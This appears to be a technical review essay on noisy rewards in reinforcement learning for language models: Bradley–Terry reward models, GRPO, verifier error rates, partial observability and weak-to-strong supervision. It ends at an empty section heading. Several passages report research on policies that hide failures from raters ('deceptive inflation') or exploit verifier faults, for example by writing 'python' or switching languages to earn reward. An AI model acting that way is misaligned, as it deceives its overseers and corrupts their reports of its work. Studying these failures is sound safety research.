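# Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning, and reward-model uncertainty in weak-to-strong learning

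## Rewards, reward models and weak supervision

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers. A person or program gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to make chatbots more helpful and better at mathematics and programming. The reward stands in for what the developers want, but it is often wrong because the person or program assigning it cannot always tell a good answer from a bad one.

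In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter language model to write proofs for problems like those in the International Mathematical Olympiad. A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, marked the proofs out of 7, using a scheme that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had written for each problem. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic, and it lists claims that earn nothing. The small model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm made the attempts with higher marks more likely. Qu and colleagues wanted marks close to those of human graders but also needed a grader fast enough to keep pace with training, so they chose GPT-OSS-20B over a larger model from the same family.

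A grader like this cannot check everything. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) hypothesizes that when one copy of a model revises a proof over several rounds in response to another copy's objections, the revisions remove the faults the grader can detect and leave a flawed proof that looks largely or completely sound to it. Graders of olympiad proofs also rely on a marking scheme and a reference solution, neither of which exists for a new theorem, as *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs* (2026) points out. Human experts can struggle with new proofs too. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a 166-page AI-written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the proof is correct but have found it very hard to read.

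What can a model learn from such a grader's scores, and does it help to know which scores are doubtful?

### True reward and proxy reward

The policy is the model being trained. It assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to a question $x$. The true reward, $r^*(x,y)$, is the score the designer would give with full knowledge of the answer's quality. The proxy reward, $r(x,y)$, is the score that training uses. For an olympiad proof, the true reward is the mark a careful expert with unlimited time would give, and the proxy reward is the mark GPT-OSS-20B gives.

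The training algorithm has access only to the proxy reward $r$. Training raises the average of $r$, but it raises the true reward only to the extent that the two rewards agree on the answers the policy comes to produce. The difference between them can range from random noise to a systematic error that the policy can learn to exploit.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Many tasks have no marking scheme, so the proxy has to come from people's judgments. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples to get a starting policy, or reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Second, that policy writes pairs of answers to the same question, people pick the better answer in each pair, and the developers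 fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model is a network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Third, the developers train the policy against the reward model.

Fitting a score to choices requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $h(x,y)$ be the hidden score behind people's judgments. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

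$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{h(x,y_1)}}{e^{h(x,y_1)}+e^{h(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(h(x,y_1)-h(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two answers with equal scores give a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Some chance is therefore built in: with a gap of 1, people pick the lower-scoring answer about 27% of the time.

The reward model $r_\phi$ is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers adjust its parameters $\phi$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising

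$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one.

The hidden score $h$ is not the true reward in the sense above, although Rafailov and colleagues write it as $r^*$ and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) calls it the "latent true reward function". If labellers reliably prefer a confident wrong proof to a hesitant right one, $h$ ranks the wrong proof higher, and a reward model that recovers $h$ perfectly reproduces the labellers' mistake.

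Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out a second limitation in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*: a Bradley–Terry reward model returns one number per answer, with no measure of uncertainty. A score of 2 looks the same whether thousands of similar comparisons support it or none do.

In the third stage the policy maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

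$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

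This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ shows why. For each question, it becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$.

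The formula also implies that if the reward model overrates one answer by an amount $e$, the odds of that answer against any other go up by a factor of $\exp(e/\beta)$. For an error of 1, the factor is 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$. A smaller $\beta$, meaning a weaker penalty, lets the policy gain more from what the reward model gets right, but it also magnifies the errors because the formula does not distinguish between the two.

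Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer, so developers use reinforcement learning to approach the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues avoided computing it by solving the formula for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The $Z(x)$ term cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference between the rewards of two answers to the same question. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), can therefore train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, though errors in the comparisons still affect the policy.

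### Group-relative advantages and verifiers

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm for the third stage, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces answers that beat the prediction. That network is typically about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which Qu and colleagues used for their proofs, does without it. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, the answers receive rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

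$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Take four proofs with marks of 7, 3, 1 and 1. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 2.45, so the advantages are roughly 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update pushes up the probability of the first proof, pushes down the last two, and gets nothing from the second. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by changing these probabilities. Since an answer counts only in relation to its peers, GRPO often needs many more answers per question than other methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

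A grader that adds the same amount to the score of every attempt at a problem does no harm under this scheme, because subtracting the mean removes the excess. The excess also disappears from the closed-form optimum, where $Z(x)$ absorbs it. Errors do harm when they differ between attempts at the same problem. When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant in the denominator of its formula, which prevents division by zero in this case. For efficiency, Qu and colleagues removed the problems that their starting model already solved at least 70% of the time and those it never solved.

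*DeepSeekMath* kept a KL penalty, with $\beta=0.04$, but put it directly in the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Some later work, including Qu and colleagues and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits the penalty. Without it, the closed-form optimum no longer describes the policy that training moves toward. Clipping restrains each update, but many small updates can still move the policy until its answers are very different from those on which anyone checked the grader.

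In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong, usually by checking it against a reference answer or a set of tests. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* uses a rule-based verifier on questions with known answers. Suppose the verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a share $p$ of the answers in a group pass. The advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for each answer that passes and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for each that fails. If one answer in 16 passes, its advantage is about 3.9, against −0.26 for each of the others, so if the verifier passes a single wrong answer on a hard question, training strongly reinforces that answer.

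Verifiers are proxies too. They can pass wrong answers, fail right ones, or check something other than what the designer intended. The last problem can arise even with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and which seems to be the safest verifier available. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed in October 2026 that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, but it does not check the proof in the paper.

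### Weak supervisors and strong students

A separate line of research starts from the difference in ability between the grader and the model, rather than from the grader's errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) considered future models that would produce work people could not reliably judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. They proposed studying that situation now by using a small model in place of the human.

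Their procedure has three steps. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels and let it label new examples; this is the weak supervisor. They fine-tune a larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included; this is the strong student. Finally they fine-tune the same large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling that it can reach under good supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the other two:

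$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, then PGR is $(70-60)/(80-60)=0.5$. A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, later work on the same problem by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, uses the same scale on held-out test sets. PGR is sensitive to chance when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the gap is only 2 points, a chance difference of one point in the student's test score shifts PGR by 0.5. Researchers can also compute PGR only on tasks where someone already has the correct answers to the test.

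The training objective, taken literally, rewards the student for copying all of its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues argue that the student could still outperform its supervisor, because a large pretrained model may already represent the task well. For example, a model that can write complicated code should have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels then only need to bring out an ability the model already has.

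Burns and colleagues also give two reasons the analogy may fail. Future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, which could make human errors easier to copy than a small model's errors are today. Current models were pretrained on a great deal of human-level work, so human-level ability may be unusually easy to bring out of them.

### Why the two matters meet

A reward model can be the strong student in weak-to-strong learning. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a weaker reward model is trained on correct preference labels and then used to label which of two answers is better. A stronger reward model is trained on those labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. If people supplied the labels instead of the weaker model, this would be the second stage of RLHF. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, attributes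 the faults of reward models to the limits of human judgment and to the models' own failures to generalise. It also lists training reward models without human labels as a weak-to-strong problem.

Work on noisy rewards and work on weak supervision both deal with scores, some of which are wrong, and in both, a practical question is which scores are reliable enough to train on. *Trust Functions* (2026) asks this about a weak supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's errors depend on the example, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise, where every label has the same chance of being wrong.

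Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), a list of open problems, describes three difficulties in supervising AI systems at or beyond the frontier of human knowledge. The supervision signal may become noisy, because the problems are so hard that experts disagree about the solution even when they agree that one exists. It may contain systematic errors, for instance from mistakes by human overseers. It may also become expensive, because each judgment requires a specialist's time or an experiment.

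An estimate of the reward model's uncertainty would most clearly help with noisy scores and limited specialist time. Training could give less weight to scores based on little evidence, and specialists could focus on the answers the reward model is least certain about. Systematic error is harder to address. Anthropic compares the problem to that of a student whose tests are marked by a less intelligent teacher, and who learns to write answers that earn high grades even when the student knows they are flawed. If the teacher makes the same mistake every time, a reward model trained on those marks may repeat the mistake with low estimated uncertainty.

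## Where errors in a learned reward come from

*Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, distinguishes two kinds of error in a reward model. Label error is inherited from the labellers, while generalisation error is introduced by the model itself. More labels of the same kind reduce only generalisation error.

### Mistakes in the judgment

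The simplest label error is a slip, where a rater means to pick one answer but clicks on the other. Suppose this happens in 10% of comparisons, regardless of what the answers are. If raters would otherwise pick the better answer 95% of the time, they now pick it $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05=86\%$ of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 2.9 to 1.8, but the better answer still scores higher. With enough comparisons, such slips compress a reward model's scores without changing their order.

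Raters also disagree because they want different things. If 60% of them prefer a short answer and 40% a thorough one, a reward model that gives each answer a single score will score the short answer 0.4 higher, which is the wrong ranking for the other 40%. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimate of that 0.4 more precise but would not remove the disagreement.

Raters agree more when the question is more definite. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, had two people judge whether 1,000 answers in mathematics and science matched a reference answer, and compared their judgments with GPT-4o's. Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Judging reasoning is harder than matching a final answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, report that about 20% of the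 labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large set of human judgments on individual steps of mathematical solutions. Eighteen AI judges had balanced accuracies between 56% and 85% (guessing would give 50%) on the harder half of a set of disputed items from marking schemes.

Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, nine leading AI judges shared so many errors that their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes.

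Raters can miss faults when they have too little time. AISI gives complex code and scientific analyses as examples of work that may take people too long, or be too difficult, to evaluate accurately. A rater with ten minutes for a long program can see whether it is tidy and well explained, but may miss a fault that takes an hour to find. The rater then favours programs that look good after ten minutes, and the labels record that preference.

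Even a careful rater with plenty of time can judge only what they can see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem, known as partial observability, using the example of an assistant that tries to install software and fails. In one run the error message appears on the screen, and in another the assistant redirects it so the user never sees it. A rater who takes a clean screen as a good sign prefers the run with the hidden error.

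Let $s$ be what actually happened, $o(s)$ what the rater saw, and $B(s'\mid o(s))$ the probability that the rater gives to $s'$ having happened. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater knows the value of every outcome and compares runs by their expected value under this belief. The hidden score behind the rater's choices is then

$$h(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o(s))\,r^*(s').$$

When $h(s)$ is above $r^*(s)$, the difference is the overestimation error. When it is below, the difference is the underestimation error.

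Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and the rater believes that a clean screen means success 80% of the time. The rater then gives 0.8 to both a failure with a hidden error message and a success that prints nothing, overestimating the first by 0.8 and underestimating the second by 0.2. Now suppose the assistant prints a long log that proves the installation worked, and the effort of reading it reduces the run's value by 0.1. This run scores 0.9, more than the success that prints nothing, although that one is worth 1.

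Lang and colleagues call hiding the failure deceptive inflation, and printing the log at a loss of true reward overjustification. They prove that if each outcome always produces the same observation, any policy that maximizes the rater's scores but not the true reward shows at least one of the two. Unlimited comparisons would not help, because the reward model would only learn $h$ more exactly. The scores would be right on average only if the rater knew exactly how the assistant behaves, including how often it hides its failures, and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. The evidence consists of proofs and small constructed examples, which show how the error arises but not how often it affects real raters.

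### Mistakes in the reward model

Even if every label were correct, the reward model would still have to score unlabelled answers. It scores them using whatever features separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones in its training data.

Many rules can fit a small set of comparisons equally well. Suppose the better answers in the data were usually longer, because good explanations take space. A rule that rewards thoroughness and a rule that rewards length would both fit. The two rules disagree only on answers that are long but empty or short but complete, and if the data contain few of these, training does little to favor the right one. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with quality in the data but does not cause it.

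Process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, can rely on surface features. In a study that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers trained a policy against such a model and then rephrased the policy's answers. The rephrasing removed 43% of the reward gained in training, so a large part of the gain had come from wording.

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike any in its training data. If its labelled proofs all came from a weak model, most of the bad ones probably contained obvious faults, and the reward model could score well by detecting those. It had little chance to learn to tell a correct proof from one with a single subtle gap, which it must do once the policy stops making obvious mistakes.

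### Wrong keys and faulty checks

A verifier's reference answer or tests may be wrong, which corresponds to label error, or its check may misjudge an answer in an unexpected form, which is closer to generalisation error. Gupta and Joshi report faults in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of problems that ask for a database query.

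Two rates describe how often a verifier is wrong. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it rewards, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it refuses to reward:

$$\text{FPR}=P(r=1\mid r^*=0),\qquad \text{FNR}=P(r=0\mid r^*=1).$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) combines a verifier's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) into a single number, $J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}$. $J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate.

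Rule-based checkers mostly fail by rejecting right answers. A checker that compares text or simple expressions may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers on mathematical answers, treating GPT-4o's judgments as correct. More than 99% of the answers the checkers passed were right, but on average they passed only 86% of the right answers, a false negative rate (FNR) of 14%. They passed as few as 78% of right answers on Skywork-OR1, a harder set of problems, and fewer than 60% on general science questions.

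Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and had two language models mark them again. Both models judged 38.5% of them correct, and when the researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand, they disagreed with only one. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation. Because the 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, may be much lower. If a checker accepts 900 correct answers and rejects 100 answers, 38 of which are correct, then 38% of its rejections are mistaken, but its FNR is 38/938, or about 4%.

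Errors also depend on how a checker is configured. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematical checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewritten answers, all of which were mathematically identical to the reference.

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results, usually fail in the other direction, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong on an untested input. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by up to 19% to 29%. On another set of programming problems, MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of such programs were wrong, so the larger set also rejected some correct programs.

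Model judges also tend to accept wrong answers, though some do the opposite. Gupta and Joshi collected these figures from several studies:

| Grader and test | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Weak judge, medical marking schemes | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak judge, science marking schemes | 19.8% | 4.4% |
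| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The studies used different questions and standards of truth, so the direction of each grader's errors is more informative than the differences in size between rows. AceMath-7B-RM is an exception to the pattern, but the wrong answers it graded were artificially corrupted, which may make them easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes. Researchers have also shown that people who try to fool model judges can often do so, even when the judge is large or built for judging.

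Rule-based checkers and tests also have exceptions. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. When a language model wrote replacement tests for programming tasks, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends more on what a verifier checks and who built it than on the family it belongs to. The form of the answer also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that checking can be highly accurate when the answer is a multiple-choice letter or an integer from 0 to 999.

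### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two verifiers with the same false positive and false negative rates can make very different errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) separates random from systematic errors and shows the difference using sums whose correct answers are easy to compute, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

The probability of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. For example, a verifier makes random errors if it passes each wrong sum with a probability of 20%, regardless of the sum or the working.

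A systematic error depends on a property of the question or the answer. For example, one of Egashira and colleagues' verifiers rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting symbol. A policy can learn to avoid the symbol, but the error doesn't reward it for wrong answers.

An exploitable error is a systematic error that rewards a kind of wrong answer the policy can learn to produce. For example, one verifier passes any answer within 10% of the correct value, so the policy can earn full reward by estimating.

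Whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that passed any answer containing the word "python". Two of their models learned to write Python-like code with an arbitrary number as its output. A third, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote the word during training, so the fault had no effect on it.

Most errors in real graders are systematic. A program or reward model that always gives the same score to the same answer makes no strictly random errors, although its errors may be too scattered for any policy to find a pattern in them. Raters' careless mistakes are the closest to random, but even these are systematic if tired raters make more of them on long answers. Partial observability can also create exploitable errors, because a policy can learn to hide its failures where the grader can't see them.

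Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat a verifier's errors as random but acknowledge that real errors can depend on the answer's content, as when certain phrases make a false positive more likely. A verifier's failures can also cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same question, though the difficulty of the questions may explain part of it.

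These differences matter because random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable ones can halt or reverse it.

### Why accuracy measured before training can mislead

A verifier's accuracy alone doesn't show what kinds of errors it makes. If half the answers in a test set are right, a verifier that rejects 20% of the right answers and accepts no wrong ones is 90% accurate, and so is one that accepts 20% of the wrong answers and rejects no right ones. Both also have a $J$ (true positive rate minus false positive rate) of 0.8. Neither number shows whether the mistakes are scattered or all occur on answers that begin with "Certainly". Accuracy also depends on the proportion of right answers. On questions so hard that only one answer in 20 is right, a verifier that rejects everything is 95% accurate.

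The mix changes during training. Sort the policy's wrong answers into kinds, such as near misses and wild guesses. Let $w_k(\pi)$ be the share of the wrong answers that are of kind $k$ under policy $\pi$, and $f_k$ the fraction of that kind that the verifier passes. Then

$$\text{FPR}(\pi)=\sum_k w_k(\pi)\,f_k.$$

The fractions $f_k$ stay fixed as long as the verifier does, but training changes the shares. Suppose a verifier passes every near miss and no other wrong answer. Its FPR is 5% if near misses make up 5% of the starting policy's wrong answers, and it rises to 90% if training raises their share to 90%.

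Egashira and colleagues found that when verifiers accepted answers close to the correct value, the false positive rate (FPR) rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 of a 500-step run. They then halved the range of accepted wrong answers by allowing errors on only one side of the correct value. This lowered the FPR at the start, but the trained models ended up worse.

Error rates can also fall or stay level during training. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English, the false negative rate started near 1 and dropped quickly as one model switched to Chinese and the other found a way to make its answers register as non-English. With a verifier that accepted wrong answers of certain lengths, the false positive rate stayed below 0.3 in most runs, apparently because the policy had trouble producing answers of those lengths. Gupta and Joshi report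 a study of MBPP's incomplete tests in which false positives did not increase over 800 training steps.

Most of the evidence on model judges points to falling accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers (its FPR) but 83% of a stronger model's. That comparison was between different models, not between stages of one training run. A weak judge of medical answers provides more direct evidence because its errors were measured as training went on. The share of newly credited points that did not deserve credit rose from 39% to 65%. Gupta and Joshi consider it still a hypothesis that verifiers with reference answers deteriorate in the same way.

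False negatives can increase too. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved complicated problems whose answers the rules handled badly. In training runs by Xu and colleagues, about 20% of all the policy's answers were correct but rejected by the checker. They also report that the share of questions with at least one such rejection rose to about half by the end of training. This is weak evidence that the checker's error rate increased, because a cumulative count can only go up, even if the error rate stays constant.

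Huang and colleagues also show that a verifier that scores better before training can be the worse choice. They fine-tuned a small language model to verify answers. On a fixed test, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. In separate training runs, they then used the original and fine-tuned models to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. After about 450 training iterations, the rewards from the fine-tuned verifier rose far above GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy, while those from the original stayed close to it.

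They detected the problem by having the policy answer 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and comparing the verifier's rewards with GPT-4o's judgments. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. This is easy when a stronger model can supply correct judgments. For a reward model trained on human preferences, people must judge the new answers, and their judgments have the same limits as the original labels.

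## What random reward errors do to reinforcement learning

Because random errors do not favour one kind of wrong answer over another, their average effect on training is easy to calculate.

### How much of the signal survives

Take a verifier that gives 1 or 0, with false positive rate $a$ and false negative rate $b$. A wrong answer earns $a$ on average and a right answer earns $1-b$. With $r^*=1$ for a right answer and $r^*=0$ for a wrong one,

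$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r^*]=a+(1-a-b)\,r^*=a+J\,r^*.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. If a share $q$ of the policy's answers is right, the mean in a large group is $a+Jq$. Subtracting it cancels the constant $a$ and leaves $J(r^*-q)$ on average. A perfect verifier would leave $r^*-q$, so the errors multiply the average result by $J$.

Suppose $a=0.1$, $b=0.2$ and half the answers are right. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the mean is 0.45. Subtracting the mean gives right answers +0.35 and wrong ones −0.35, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 under a perfect verifier. The errors shrink the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.7, but the average for right answers is still positive, so on average training still makes them more likely.

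A single update can still be badly wrong. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a verifier with $a=0.1$ passes at least one of them 57% of the time. If exactly one passes, it gets an advantage of about 2.6. The next random error rewards a different wrong answer, and over many updates the effects of these errors cancel out.

This scatter probably harms training more than the shrinkage does. Plesner and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying every gradient by 0.7 would barely change its steps. The scatter does change them, and averaging it out takes more answers.

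GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and errors change that too. The average advantage of right answers over wrong ones becomes

$$\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{m(1-m)},\qquad m=a+Jq.$$

When half the answers are right, dividing by the standard deviation barely changes the effect of the errors. The standard deviation is 0.5 without errors and 0.497 with them, so the gap falls from 2 to 1.41, again about 70% of its clean size. On a hard question where one answer in 20 is right, the division makes the errors shrink the gap much more. False positives among the many wrong answers raise the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.34, and the gap falls from 4.6 to 2.0, or 45% of its clean size. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, in general, the errors multiply the expected gradient by $J$ times the ratio of the clean standard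 deviation to the noisy one. For Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but skips the division, the factor is exactly $J$.

### Learning above, at and below zero

Rad and colleagues turn this into a prediction about whole training runs. They treat each question as a separate problem in which the policy gives a right answer with probability $q$. In the simplest version, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, GRPO changes $q$ at the rate

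$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[q(1-q)\big]^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The square makes learning slow when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because its groups then contain few contrasts to learn from. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction.

When $J$ is above zero, $q$ rises toward 1, and when $J$ is zero, $q$ drifts at random. When $J$ is below zero, meaning the verifier passes wrong answers more often than right ones, $q$ falls toward 0.

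Rad and colleagues sum up the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors change how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. They estimate that a verifier with $J=0.5$ needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. That estimate leaves out the change in the standard deviation. For $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, their method gives a slowdown of 1.4 times, whereas the policy would improve 2.2 times more slowly on the hard question above.

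They tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They ran each program against unit tests, treated the result as the truth, and then flipped the reward at random for each answer. They did five runs per setting, each lasting 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems. The untrained model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

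| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction changed at zero, as predicted. The noisy runs were still improving when training stopped, so it is unclear whether they would eventually have reached 20.8%.

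The run at $J=-0.1$ fell much faster than the runs at $J=0.3$ rose, although its $J$ is closer to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer answers, which hit the length limit and score zero even when they would have been correct. These extra false negatives would push $J$ down further. If so, a verifier with $J$ slightly below zero is more dangerous than the formula implies.

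At $J=0.3$, false negatives did less damage than false positives. Rad and colleagues present this as support for their theory of late training, but the theory predicts the opposite, because the remaining error should shrink as $1/t^2$ when there are no false negatives and only as $1/t$ when there are some. The standard deviation explains the result better. On a question that the policy gets right 12.8% of the time, a false negative rate of 0.7 leaves a gap of 1.56 between the advantages of right and wrong answers, while a false positive rate of 0.7 leaves a gap of 0.68. By the same formula, false positives become less harmful than false negatives once the policy gets more than half its answers right. The usual advice that false positives are worse may therefore apply mainly to hard questions, at least while the errors are random.

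Plesner and colleagues ran 25 combinations of false negative and false positive rates, but their method could not separate the effects of the two errors. For each group of answers, they decided once at random whether to apply false negatives and once whether to apply false positives. Either error alone gave every answer in the group the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from that group. Swapping the two rates therefore left the distribution of advantages unchanged.

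The "rate, not fate" result assumes that the groups are large and the steps small, so that averages describe what happens. It also assumes that the policy sometimes produces a right answer, since training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears, and that the errors are random. Rad and colleagues' equations allow the error rates to change over time, but a policy that learns to trigger false positives can push $J$ below zero mid-run.

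There must also be no KL penalty. With one, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back toward the starting policy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors always lower that balance point. If $q_0$ is the starting policy's chance of a right answer, the odds at the balance point satisfy

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{J}{\beta\sigma}\Big).$$

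Suppose the starting policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time. With $\beta=1$, training with a perfect verifier raises this to 68%, but a verifier with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$ raises it only to 50%, however long training continues. With $\beta=0.1$, both end above 99.9%. This formula assumes that every round of training reaches its exact optimum, but it suggests that random errors cause a large permanent loss of accuracy only when the KL penalty is strong.

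### Errors per question and errors per answer

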